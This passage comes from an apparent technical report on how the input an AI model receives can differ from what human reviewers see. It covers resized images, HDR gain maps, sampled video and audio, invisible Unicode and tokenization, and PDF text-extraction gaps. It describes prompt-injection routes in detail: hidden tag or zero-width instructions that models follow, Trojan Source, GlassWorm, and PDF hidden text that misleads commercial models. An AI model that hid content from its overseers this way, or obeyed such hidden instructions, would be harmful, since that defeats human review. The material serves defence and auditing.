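Resampling matters when interpreting test scores because the people who write the answer keys look at full-size pictures. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite an audit that attributed 86.9% of a strong model's mistakes in visual mathematics to faulty perception. The judge in that audit was another model, which had no way to check whether the relevant detail had reached the model being tested. Some of those mistakes may have occurred because the pipeline left out that detail.

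It is unknown how many different images become identical when resized. These exact collisions need special conditions. Cakiroglu and colleagues could construct them for 17 of 20 resize settings, all with whole-number reduction factors, and natural photographs rarely have dimensions that give such a factor. When the researchers resized 200 benchmark pictures to fit, only eight could carry a clearly legible mark. Robust scaling does not rule out collisions, because it limits the influence of a few pixels but still discards information. Area averaging, one such method, allowed exact collisions at every factor for which the researchers reconstructed it.

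### Files that decode in more than one way

Two programs can decode the same file into different pictures, even before any resampling. With JPEG the differences are normally slight. The format stores colour more coarsely than brightness and rounds off fine detail, and decoders use slightly different arithmetic to rebuild the pixels. Larger differences come from optional features that some programs support and others ignore.

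One of these is the orientation tag, a number from 1 to 8 that tells software how to turn or mirror a picture. Many phones store the pixels in the order in which the sensor recorded them and add this tag. Photo viewers apply it, as does OpenCV by default, but Pillow does not apply it unless the developer calls a separate function. If a pipeline ignores the tag, a receipt photographed upright may reach the model on its side. The image still contains all the information, so misreading the total would be a model error. But if a picture arrives upside down, the person on the left in the manager's view is on the right in the model's, so a model that reads its input correctly will still give the wrong answer about who stood where.

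Transparency causes more trouble. A PNG file can give each pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1, known as the alpha channel. The viewer then mixes the pixel's colour C with the background B:

displayed colour = α × C + (1 − α) × B

A file with transparency usually doesn't specify a background, so the software chooses one. Suppose the expense form includes a signature in black ink on a transparent background. On a white page, the manager sees a black signature. If the pipeline fills the background with black, the ink and its surroundings both have the value 0, and the signature disappears. Some software drops the alpha channel and uses the stored colours of every pixel, including fully transparent ones. This can add content that the manager never saw.

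High dynamic range (HDR) photographs contain two versions by design. The file has an ordinary base picture, which any program can open, and a second image, the gain map, which records how much to brighten or darken each part on a screen that can show very bright highlights. The international standard ISO 21496-1, published in 2025, covers the accompanying metadata. Leaving aside two small offsets that keep the arithmetic stable, a compatible viewer computes

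HDR value = base value × 2^(w × g)

where g comes from the gain map and w lies between 0 and 1. A pixel with g = 1 is twice as bright at full strength. The viewer sets w according to how much brightness the screen has to spare, which depends on the device, its brightness setting and the light in the room. The human view of one file can therefore change when someone carries a phone outdoors, so a reference view has to specify whether HDR is on.

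Both versions normally show the same scene with only cosmetic differences, but the format does not guarantee this. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) showed that software that checks only the base picture can miss what an HDR screen displays.

### Frames between samples

With video, the pipeline can also skip moments in time. Gemini's standard mode keeps one frame in every 30 from an ordinary phone video, which is nearest-neighbour sampling in time. Averaging the 30 frames would use them all but produce a blur.

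Suppose the employee also claims for a damaged suitcase and attaches a video of a baggage handler dropping it. If an event lasts d seconds and the software takes a frame every T seconds, the chance that at least one frame catches the event is d / T, up to a maximum of 1. At one frame per second, a 0.4-second fall has a 40% chance of appearing, and only events that last at least a second are certain to appear. In the 60% of cases where no frame catches the fall, the model receives the suitcase in the handler's arms and then on the ground, and has to infer what happened in between.

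Aliasing also happens in time. In a video sampled at one frame per second, a warning light that flashes once a second appears to be always on or always off, depending on when the first frame falls. A wheel that makes three quarters of a turn clockwise each second appears to make a quarter turn counterclockwise. A model that accurately describes these frames can therefore be wrong about the recording.

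Sampling can also give the model an image that reviewers miss. An image shown for a single frame lasts a thirtieth of a second, and most viewers would miss it or fail to read it. If the sampler picks that frame, it represents a whole second of video in the model input. The frame still counts as part of the human view, as an unread footnote does, so a reviewer who misses it counts as inattentive, which is harsh on someone watching at normal speed. A company that relies on video evidence could specify frame-by-frame playback as its reference view, or give reviewers the sampled frames.

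### Sound

A digital recording is a row of numbers, like a row of pixels, and Quiring and colleagues note that the same signal theory applies to both. A CD has 44,100 samples per second for each channel. Speech-recognition software commonly works at 16,000 samples per second. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, that rate can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, while young people can hear up to about 20,000 hertz.

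If the software filters a recording properly before resampling it to 16,000 samples per second, the filter removes everything above 8,000 hertz. Without the filter, a whistle at 10,000 hertz becomes a false tone at 6,000. Filtering removes little that matters for speech, because most of what distinguishes one word from another lies below 8,000 hertz. Older telephone systems cut off at about 4,000 hertz, which is one reason callers confuse "s" with "f" when spelling out a name. Filtering at 8,000 hertz does much more harm to tasks that depend on high-pitched sounds, such as diagnosing a worn bearing or identifying a bat.

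Software usually combines stereo audio into one channel by averaging the left and right, which can remove more than resampling does. If an interviewer recorded each speaker on a separate channel, a listener with headphones can follow both when they talk at once, but the model receives a single mixed track. If both channels carry the same voice but one is wired in reverse, the signals cancel out and the model receives silence, although a listener with headphones still hears the voice.

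The research on deliberate scaling described here concerns still images. Trail of Bits lists voice systems as future work, and nobody has yet published comparable success rates for resampled audio.

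## Text: invisible characters, tokens and assembled prompts

What a reviewer sees of the typed note in the expense claim can differ from what the model receives, even though text isn't resampled. Extraction software usually passes on every code point it finds, but a screen may hide some, show them in a different order, or make them look like other characters. More differences arise when the tokenizer divides the text and the application assembles the prompt.

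### Code points that a screen hides, reorders or disguises

In October 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* described a text file that appeared in the author's browser as two square brackets with nothing between them. A script that lists code points found twelve characters inside the brackets, which spell out the blog's name. They are tag characters, an invisible second copy of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text and has largely abandoned that use. A few emoji still need them, including the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, and an early version of Microsoft's detector kept raising false alarms on harmless emails that contained those flags (Microsoft, 2026).

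Zero-width characters are also invisible but have everyday uses. One keeps neighbouring letters from joining in Persian, and another combines several emoji into one picture. Display-order controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and often share a line with English words or numbers. They change the order of characters on the screen but not in storage. If the employee's note stored 05.48 between suitable controls, the manager would see 84.50, while the model would receive 05.48 and the controls.

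Look-alike letters are visible but easily mistaken for one another. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have the same shape in most fonts but different code points. Swapping one look-alike for another in a web address can send a program to a different site. In 2025 a contributor to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, replaced an ordinary letter with a look-alike in a proposed code change. According to Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue*, no human reviewer or automated check noticed.

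| Kind of character | Ordinary use | Human view | Model input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Three flag emoji | Nothing | Extra tokens |
| Zero-width characters | Persian and Indic scripts, combined emoji | Usually nothing | Extra tokens |
| Display-order controls | Hebrew or Arabic mixed with English | Text in display order | Text in stored order, plus the controls |
| Look-alike letters | Writing in another alphabet | The familiar letter | Tokens for a different letter |

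A complete list of invisible characters is hard to compile because whether a character is visible depends on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) took the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters and tested them in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style text file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, though according to the study some may show up elsewhere. Several readers of the Language Log post saw a string of accented letters and boxes between the brackets because their browsers had misidentified the file's encoding. One reader using Safari saw brackets of unequal height. A reference view for text, like one for a PDF, therefore has to specify the display program.

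### Why the tokenizer keeps them

Fonts play no part in tokenization. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. To build a tokenizer, software splits a large collection of text into bytes, the units in which computers store text, and uses those bytes as the first vocabulary. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

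Because every byte is in the vocabulary, the tokenizer can encode any string, including characters that were rare or absent in the original collection. A tag character takes up four bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode. The Language Log file therefore has 51 bytes: 48 for the twelve tag characters, two for the brackets and one for the line ending. Without any merges, the invisible part would become 48 tokens and the visible part two. A token count far above what the visible text needs is therefore a warning sign, which developers can check for when an API returns the count.

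A model may receive those tokens without being able to interpret them. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted on Language Log, suspects that models learned to read tag characters because their training data contained some.

Invisible characters can also disrupt software without carrying any message. From February to May 2026, Microsoft recorded a phishing campaign that put a single tag character in the middle of words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter that searched for it would find no match. A tokenizer might split the word into "fun", an unfamiliar character and "ding". Microsoft's detector flagged about 21,000 emails on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day, and the daily count later peaked at 2.37 million. The trick seems to have helped the senders little against Microsoft's own email protection, which flagged over 99% of the messages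 through checks unrelated to the invisible character, such as the sender's reputation.

### Do models follow instructions that people can't see?

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tests whether models follow invisible instructions placed in ordinary-looking text. The title refers to reversing the roles in a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and machines supposedly can't. The experiment collected 8,308 outputs from five OpenAI and Anthropic models, with the instructions encoded in either tag characters or zero-width characters. It also varied the wording of the hidden instruction, how much help the model got decoding it (four levels), and whether the model could use tools.

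Tool use made a large difference. Graves reports it as Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The formula gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 1% to 6% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. By convention, 0.8 or more is a large effect. The biggest effect of tools was 1.37, which would correspond to a rise from 0% to 40%, or from 10% to about 71%. Tools probably help because a model with a programming tool can have a program decode the characters, which is easier than working them out token by token.

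Explicit decoding instructions raised compliance by as much as 95 percentage points for one model and encoding. But such instructions have to be readable, so a reviewer might spot them. The trials with little or no help are therefore a better guide to how models would respond to a document that has to look harmless.

OpenAI's models were better at decoding zero-width characters, and Anthropic's were better at decoding tag characters. A company that tested only one encoding on one provider's model could therefore wrongly conclude that its system was safe. The differences between all ten pairs of models were statistically significant, even after correcting for multiple comparisons.

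These results show that the hidden characters reached the models and that some models acted on them. They don't measure the risk for an average email or expense claim. The test included no Google models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those tested. A stronger model could be better at decoding a hidden message but also at recognising it as suspicious, so it is hard to predict whether newer models would act on such messages more or less often.

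### From Trojan Source to GlassWorm

Programmers faced this problem before users of language models did. A compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, reads characters in their stored order, while a reviewer reads them in display order. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that control characters that change display order could exploit this difference, so a reviewer might approve code that looked correct while the compiler built something else. Most compilers accepted these characters inside comments and quoted text, where they have legitimate uses.

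Boucher and Anderson gave software makers 99 days to prepare before publishing, according to *Trojan Source* (2021), the announcement on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. The best-known version of the work concerned compilers, but it grew out of an earlier project in which they used similar characters to disrupt language models for machine translation and toxic-content filtering.

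The compiler problem also affects people who use AI programming agents but never review code. These agents often ask the user to approve a command before running it. Even when this step works as designed, it gives no protection if the command on the screen differs from the one being approved. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that display-order controls in the text can cause this mismatch.

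GlassWorm, a long-running malware campaign, used invisible characters on a much larger scale. The attackers hid a program in text that looked empty, and a few visible lines of code extracted and ran it. In October 2025 the campaign reached Open VSX, a public registry of extensions for code editors. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reported seven compromised extensions with more than 10,700 downloads. Makari's *Glassworm Is Back* (2026) found at least 151 affected repositories (shared code projects) on GitHub, most of them apparently compromised between 3 and 9 March 2026. The total was probably higher because owners had already deleted many other affected repositories.

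The attackers surrounded the hidden code with believable changes, such as small bug fixes and edits to documentation. Makari suspects that they used AI to write these, since tailoring more than 151 changes by hand would take too long. Reviewers could still see the lines that extracted the hidden program, and Makari searched for that pattern. But to spot the attack from those lines, a reviewer would have had to wonder why a program was decoding a string that looked empty.

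The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) reported that GlassWorm stole developers' login details, which attackers could then use to spread it further, but that it did not spread by itself. Some early accounts had exaggerated the threat, describing a self-replicating worm with 35,800 downloads, a count that bots had inflated. The foundation, which runs Open VSX, declared the incident closed on 21 October 2025 and announced automatic scans of new extensions. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) later reported two more malicious extensions from a cluster linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installs across Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace.

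Accounts also differ on which invisible characters the attackers used. Most, including Makari's, name private-use characters, which Unicode leaves free for anyone to define. iTnews names variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of the same symbol, and Makari's published code sample works on those. A filter that removed only one kind might therefore miss some of the malware.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, added invisible Unicode to its list in April 2026. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) gives GlassWorm as its example and mentions prompt injection as a related use. MITRE rates the technique as hard to prevent because it relies on normal features of computer systems, and recommends looking for files that contain unusually many invisible characters and then run code. This advice makes sense for malware, but a company that sends expense claims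 to a model has an easier task, because it can remove or flag most of these characters before the model receives them.

### What code hosts and AI companies flag

GitHub began to warn about display-order controls in October 2021, just before the Trojan Source announcement. In its notice, *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), GitHub told users they could ignore the warning if the characters were intentional. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) extended the warning to hidden Unicode text in general and noted that AI might interpret a file differently from how it appears. In both notices, GitHub advises reviewers to open the file in an editor that shows the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, which highlights them by default. Atlassian highlights display-order controls in Bitbucket, Jira and Confluence.

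These warnings can miss a look-alike letter, because it is neither hidden nor out of order. In the comments on his post *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, told a reader that GitHub's new warning didn't help with the swapped letter. GitHub told him it was working on a fix. Meanwhile, Stenberg's team added a check that scans every file in the project. The check can be strict because curl's files contain almost only basic Latin characters. A company with Greek or Ukrainian customers could not reject non-Latin letters so readily.

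AI products have changed too, though less visibly. In 2024, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that had let attackers use tag characters to steal data, according to press coverage cited by Language Log. Microsoft can also capture an email as an image and run OCR on it to recover the text the recipient sees. This requires no list of invisible characters, but it takes more computing and can introduce OCR errors. The *Reverse CAPTCHA* results imply that in early 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic removed all invisible characters on the route that Graves tested.

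### One string, several sequences of tokens

Even a string without any unusual characters can reach a model in more than one form. A tokenizer always turns the same text into the same tokens, its *canonical tokenization*, but the vocabulary usually allows others. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, give a simple example from the open model Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary contains "The", "T" and "he" as separate tokens. With invented numbers, the two sequences might be:

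- The = [500]
- T + he = [20, 310]

Both decode to the same three letters. A word of n letters can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so "having" would have 32 possible tokenizations if the vocabulary contained every piece.

Suppose a tokenizer encodes "The" as token 500. A model generates its answer one token at a time, so it can instead choose tokens 20 and 310, which together also spell "The". If the application saves the answer as text, the log contains only "The", and tokenizing the log later gives 500, a token the model never chose. In symbols, decode(encode(x)) = x holds for ordinary text, but encode(decode(t)) = t may not hold for a token sequence t. This can happen as early as the second turn of a conversation, because the application usually sends the model's first answer back as text.

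Both sequences contain the same words and support the same claims, so this is not a divergence in the sense used for the expense claim. However, an auditor who reruns a logged prompt may not reproduce the original run exactly, even if the text, model and all settings match.

Dong and Qin measured how often this happens by having four small open models answer mathematics questions, turning each answer into text and back into tokens, and comparing the result with the original tokens. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, up to 5.2% of the answers changed. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, no more than 0.39% of the answers changed. An affected answer differed in 2.6 tokens on average, so at most 0.08% of all tokens changed in any combination. Most changes merged tokens that the model had written separately.

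Models also cope fairly well with unusual tokenizations. Zheng and colleagues ran three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 20 standard tests, first with canonical tokens and then with the same text split at random into smaller tokens.

| Model | Performance kept, random tokens | Performance kept, one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
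| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The model with the best normal scores lost the least, which suggests that today's much stronger models would lose even less. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the loss depends on the language, so results for English may not apply to other languages.

The canonical tokens for a number are not always the best ones. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000. Accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, although the text had not changed. An amount such as 84.50 is too short for the grouping to matter, but an annual budget might be long enough.

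### Retokenization drift in training

The difference between text and tokens matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, software scores them, and training makes the tokens of successful answers more likely. The training software needs the exact tokens the model generated. If the software receives text and tokenizes it again, it may reward the token "The" when the model generated "T" and "he", a mismatch engineers call retokenization drift.

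vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from October 2025 on the blog of a popular program for running models, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, while the tokenizer later produces HAV + ING. The post links such drift to unstable training but offers no measurements. Dong and Qin tried to fill the gap by splitting some tokens on purpose. They computed how far the split moved a training update, and divided that by how far the update moved when they replaced the whole batch of answers with a different one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 gave a ratio of 0.556. The change in tokens thus had more than half the effect of using entirely different data.

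It is less clear that this harms the finished model. Dong and Qin compared 18 pairs of training runs on school mathematics, and in 14 pairs the run with the original tokens ended with higher accuracy. The average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero. They had split a tenth of the tokens for this comparison, over a hundred times the highest rate they found when they converted answers to text and back. Retokenization alone is therefore probably a small problem for most training runs.

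Drift can also change the text itself. To use a tool, an agent writes a request in a structured format. Software parses the request, stores it, and later writes it out again for the next prompt, often with different spacing. According to the vLLM post, the parser may also correct formatting mistakes, so the model's error appears in neither the log nor the next prompt. Dong and Qin parsed and rewrote nine tool requests, and the text changed in all nine. They had constructed these cases, so the result doesn't indicate how common such changes are.

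The usual solution is to store the token numbers. vLLM has been able to return them for both the prompt and the answer since version 0.10.2. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that keeps the numbers from earlier turns and tokenizes only new messages. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a system that swaps in the original tokens when the text of an earlier answer reappears in a prompt. LMSYS (2026), which develops similar software, calls the principle "Token-In-Token-Out".

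A company that uses a commercial model often can't keep a record of the token IDs. Microsoft notes in its Agent Lightning documentation that OpenAI's public API returns token counts and probabilities but not token IDs. The company can save the text it sent and received, but has to trust the provider for the rest.

### What the application adds

A complete record of the employee's note still leaves out the company's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt. Suppose that under these instructions, claims under 100 euros need no receipt, but the manager is using an older policy that requires one. The model and the manager could read the same PDF correctly and still reach different decisions. The system prompt is a deliberate part of the pipeline, but a manager checking the model's decision needs to see it, because the PDF alone doesn't explain the result.

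A chat template determines how the application joins the parts of the prompt and marks where each begins. Developers rarely see the result. According to the vLLM post, one version of a Llama model can work with several templates, and Microsoft's documentation warns that the same request can produce substantially different tokens in different frameworks. Most of these differences don't matter because the wording normally stays the same, but they can matter if a template leaves out part of a message or puts it under the wrong speaker.

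Models usually have a special token for each marker, but the same characters can also occur as ordinary tokens, such as when someone types them. Only the special token officially starts a new message, but the two look identical on screen, so an auditor who has only a text log can't tell which one the model received. Dong and Qin found a few answers in which a model had spelled out a marker in ordinary tokens.

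An application that fetches only matching passages can miss an important one. With a 60-page travel policy, it might score each passage for similarity to the claim and add the three most similar to the prompt. It could well find the limit for client dinners on page 12 but miss the alcohol exclusion on page 41 because that passage doesn't mention dinners. The manager, who knows the whole policy, may assume the model received all of it. The model's answer can follow correctly from the passages it received and still violate the policy.

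### What the application cuts or rewrites

When a conversation grows too long for the prompt, the application has to leave something out. Suppose the application allows 8,000 tokens per prompt, and the instructions take up 1,000 and the policy 5,000. Only 2,000 tokens remain for a conversation that has grown to 6,000. If the software keeps the most recent messages, it drops the first 4,000 tokens, perhaps including the employee's remark that the client had already paid half the bill. The employee can still scroll up and read that remark, but the model no longer receives it. Current models accept far longer prompts, but an agent that opens many files can fill those too.

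An application may have a model summarise old messages instead of dropping them, then continue with the summary. This step, called compaction, is common in harnesses, the programs that run agents and carry out their tool requests. *Polar* (2026), which describes a training system for such agents, lists compaction, injection and replacement among the ways a harness manages what the model receives. A summary keeps more of the conversation than truncation does, but it can introduce errors. For example, "The client will pay half if we send the invoice by Friday" might become "the client will pay half", and the model can't tell from the summary that the payment was conditional.

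Some pipelines remove the model's earlier reasoning. *Miles v0.1* (2026), another account of a training system, lists this as one reason the tokens at one stage stop matching those at the next. A user who reads the reasoning in the transcript may refer back to it ("use the second method you considered"), even though the model no longer has it. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents, each of which starts with its own prompt. A restriction the user gave the main agent reaches the others only if the main agent passes it on.

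Logs of complete prompts would make such changes fairly easy to find. *Agent Lightning v1.0* combines two model calls into one training example only if the later prompt begins with the whole earlier prompt and the answer to it. An auditor could use the same test on ordinary conversations. If a prompt fails, the application has cut, rewritten or rearranged something since the previous turn, and comparing the two prompts will show where. The test works on text as well as tokens, but the auditor needs the full prompt that the application assembled. Many chat products save only the messages that appear on the screen.

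## PDFs and scans: the page shown and the text extracted

A PDF viewer only has to draw the shapes on a page, while extraction software has to work out which code points they stand for. The manager's viewer can therefore display 84.50 correctly while extraction software gets a different amount from the same file.

### Two readings of one page

To display 84.50, the PDF stores a position, a font and five character codes. The codes are specific to the font, so code 17 might select the drawing of an 8. The viewer finds each drawing and paints it without any information identifying it as a digit.

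An extraction program starts from the same codes but needs their meaning. As Liu and Ming explain, it tries up to three sources in turn:

1. a character map in the font, which lists the Unicode text for each code
2. if there is no map, the names of the glyphs, such as "eight" or "period"
3. if the names don't help either, the code itself, treated as a code point.

The viewer doesn't use the character map to display the page, so a wrong entry changes the extracted text but not how the page looks. A PDF can also include an accessibility label that provides replacement text for part of a page. For example, if a menu opens with an ornate capital drawn as a picture, the label supplies the letter for screen readers. Some extraction programs return the label instead of the original characters, and others ignore it.

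ISO 32000, the international standard for PDF, does not require the displayed page and the extracted text to match, and there were good reasons for keeping them separate. A single glyph can stand for two letters, as the joined "fi" does in many books, so searching and copying need a separate map from glyphs to letters. The label on an ornate capital supplies text that the drawing lacks. Liu and Ming therefore don't treat either the page or the text as defective. PDF is much older than language models, and its designers did not plan for a person to approve the page while a model acted on the text.

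### Four families of gap

Liu and Ming systematically searched the PDF standard for places where the page shown and the text extracted can differ. They started from the Arlington PDF Model, which sets out the standard's rules in machine-readable tables, and had a language model suggest where two reasonable programs might behave differently. They then tested the suggestions by running generated files through several PDF programs. Of 532 groups of test files, 154 gave different results in different programs, and 72 of those differed in the extracted text. Merging groups with the same cause left 25 confirmed gaps. Liu and Ming found no counterpart for 14 of them in earlier research on PDF-based attacks, and they don't claim the list is complete.

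| Family | Gaps | On the page | In the extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | Ordinary text | Different text, from the character map or an accessibility label |
| Hidden text | 11 | Nothing extra | Additional text |
| Reading-order split | 3 | Words in their visual order | The same words in another order |
| Font-decoding split | 8 | Ordinary text | Wrong, scrambled or missing characters |

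Hidden text includes white letters on a white page, transparent or microscopic letters, text beyond the edge of the page, and text in a layer that is switched off. It also includes text under an opaque shape, such as the names left in badly redacted court filings.

Reading-order splits occur because a PDF can draw its contents in any order. Liu and Ming illustrate this with a table of six cells:

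| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

A PDF can draw the whole left column of a table before the right one, and a program that follows the drawing order extracts the text in that order. Suppose an expense table has "dinner", "taxi" and "hotel" on the left and 84.50, 22.00 and 140.00 on the right. A person reads across the rows and sees each item with its price. The extracted text is "dinner, taxi, hotel, 84.50, 22.00, 140.00", which puts the price of the dinner next to the hotel. A model might work out the right pairs from the pattern, but if one amount were blank, the extracted text would not show which item had no price.

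Other programs work out the word order from each word's position on the page, which gives the right result here. This method can fail on a magazine page, where readers go down one column before starting the next.

Extracted text can differ from the visible page when a font lacks a character map or other details. Viewers usually display such fonts correctly, but extraction programs have to infer the characters, and their results differ. From one of Liu and Ming's test pages, which shows ABC, some programs extracted ABC, one returned CAB, and others returned the internal names of the three glyphs. With another file, some programs read the codes in pairs and produced Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of the visible English.

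Software that screens PDFs for hidden text can't catch the other three families, because every word on those pages is visible. Screening also misses some hidden text. OpenDataLoader, the only extraction program in the study that advertised filters against prompt injection, still let through eight of the eleven kinds. The Chinese service Kimi filtered out most whole hidden paragraphs but often missed hidden fragments attached to a visible line.

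Stricter filters can remove legitimate text. Scanning software commonly stores the text it has recognised as invisible characters on top of the page image, so that people can search the scan. A filter that deleted all invisible text would delete the entire text layer of those files.

### How many gaps reached the models

Liu and Ming first ran 25 one-page files, one for each gap, through 16 PDF programs. Ten of these both display pages and extract text, so Liu and Ming could compare each program's text with its own picture of the page. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest gaps, with 9, and PDFium, the engine that Google's Chrome browser uses, had the most, with 22. Acrobat's count is low partly because its text export crashed or came out blank on several of the font files, and Liu and Ming did not count these failures as gaps. The six programs that only extract or convert text each had between 10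 and 20 gaps.

In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested whether the wrong text changed a model's answers. They sent short documents to seven commercial services through their APIs, with ordinary requests to summarise the document or answer a question from it. The documents contained false claims or altered answers but no instructions to the model. The researchers tried each of the 36 combinations of gap and request ten times on each service. They counted a gap as exposed if the model presented the invisible version as part of the document at least once.

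Every service exposed some of the 25 gaps, from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. One success in ten is a lenient criterion, but it made little difference to the totals, because 161 of the 169 combinations of gap, request type and service that succeeded at all did so at least eight times. As a control, Liu and Ming removed the gap from each document and left the visible text and the request unchanged. None of the 1,260 control runs produced the false claim or answer, which rules out lucky guesses and leading questions as explanations.

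These counts measure how many ways of splitting a PDF a service lets through. They don't measure how likely an ordinary expense claim is to mislead a model, because every test document was designed to contain a conflict.

Services also differed in which families they let through. GPT-5.4 exposed every override and every kind of hidden text. Ten of Gemini 3's twelve gaps were hidden text. Alibaba's Qwen-Long exposed all three reading-order splits, which suggests that its software follows the drawing order.

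The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which exposed 15 gaps, is harder to explain. If Claude received page images alongside the text, as Anthropic's documentation describes, the correct answer was in the image, but the model still repeated the wrong one from the text. Supplying both versions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will compare them.

### The same model by other routes

One can infer little from a model's name about how it receives a PDF. When Liu and Ming repeated the tests in the companies' web chat products, the number of exposed gaps rose for two services, fell for four and stayed the same for one.

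| Service | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

The Qwen row compares Qwen-Long through the API with Qwen 3.5 in web chat, so the difference may come partly from the models and not just from how they were accessed.

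Cloud companies that resell a model can also change the result. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's API but 17 through Microsoft's Azure, which appeared to filter out text that was tiny, flattened or off the page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 gaps through Anthropic and the same number through Amazon's Bedrock.

Running a model on one's own computer keeps the file private but doesn't remove the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for this, have their own PDF software. Ollama put the wrong text into the model's input for 16 gaps and LM Studio did so for 17, timing out on three more. Neither was vulnerable to misleading accessibility labels, because neither reads them. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the commercial services, since Liu and Ming inspected the input here and counted wrong text whether or not the model gave a wrong answer.

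Comparing models from the same company gives further evidence that the ingestion pipeline matters more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a good deal in ability but exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.5 exposed 18, three fewer than GPT-5.4. The three that disappeared were tiny, flattened and off-page text, as on Azure.

### When the length of the file changes the route

With one-page files, Gemini's web chat looked like the safest product in the study because it exposed none of the gaps, as one would expect if it read only a picture of each page. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages before the test page. Gemini's web chat still exposed none at 40 and 80 pages, but at 120 pages it exposed 21, including every override and every kind of hidden text. That was more than Gemini's API exposed with a one-page file.

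The most likely explanation is that the product switches to text extraction for long files, since every page image adds to the processing required. The tests place the switch somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, and users get no notice of it. The Claude app has a similar, published threshold of 100 pages, above which, as described earlier, it stops analysing pictures in PDFs.

A company that tests a service on single claims would not notice such a switch. It needs to test with files as long as the longest it expects to send.

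The exact counts may be out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since March 2026, and the companies may have changed their PDF software too. Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper, and were still in contact with them when it appeared. The underlying weakness probably remains, at least across file formats, because Li's tests of Office files in October 2026 found that text extraction still misled products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

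### Identifying hidden PDF software with test files

Companies rarely say which program extracts the text from an uploaded PDF. But each program makes characteristic mistakes, so a customer can upload a file with known gaps, ask for the text and infer from the answer which program was used.

Liu and Ming built a four-page test file for this purpose, with pages that test the character map, the reading order and two kinds of missing font information. Together, the results from the four pages distinguished all 16 programs in the study. In a separate test, two one-page files were enough to distinguish seven PDF loaders for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models.

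The method is less exact with a commercial product, because the service may clean up the text, split it into passages or run OCR, and any of these can obscure the pattern. A program's name in a log is not conclusive either. Kimi's web chat once displayed a log in which it used the extraction program PyPDF2, but its final answer didn't match that program's output. Liu and Ming therefore recommend treating the results as evidence of how a service handles PDFs. This is more useful to the manager anyway, because it indicates which version of a page the model is likely to receive.

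### A scanner for suspicious structure

A company could detect most gaps by rendering each page, running OCR on the image and comparing the result with the text layer. With common free software, this took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per PDF on average for a collection of academic papers. Their own scanner took less than 0.3 seconds. It checks the file, without rendering the page, for structures that can make the extracted text differ from what is shown, such as replacement text, unpainted letters, switched-off layers and fonts without a character map.

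The scanner flagged the test file for each of the 25 gaps, as expected, since Liu and Ming wrote its rules for those gaps. Its false alarm rate is more informative. Liu and Ming ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, and counted findings where the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap.

| Family | Web PDFs flagged with high confidence | Academic papers flagged with high confidence |
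|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.28% | 0.04% |
| Reading order | 0.00% | 0.00% |
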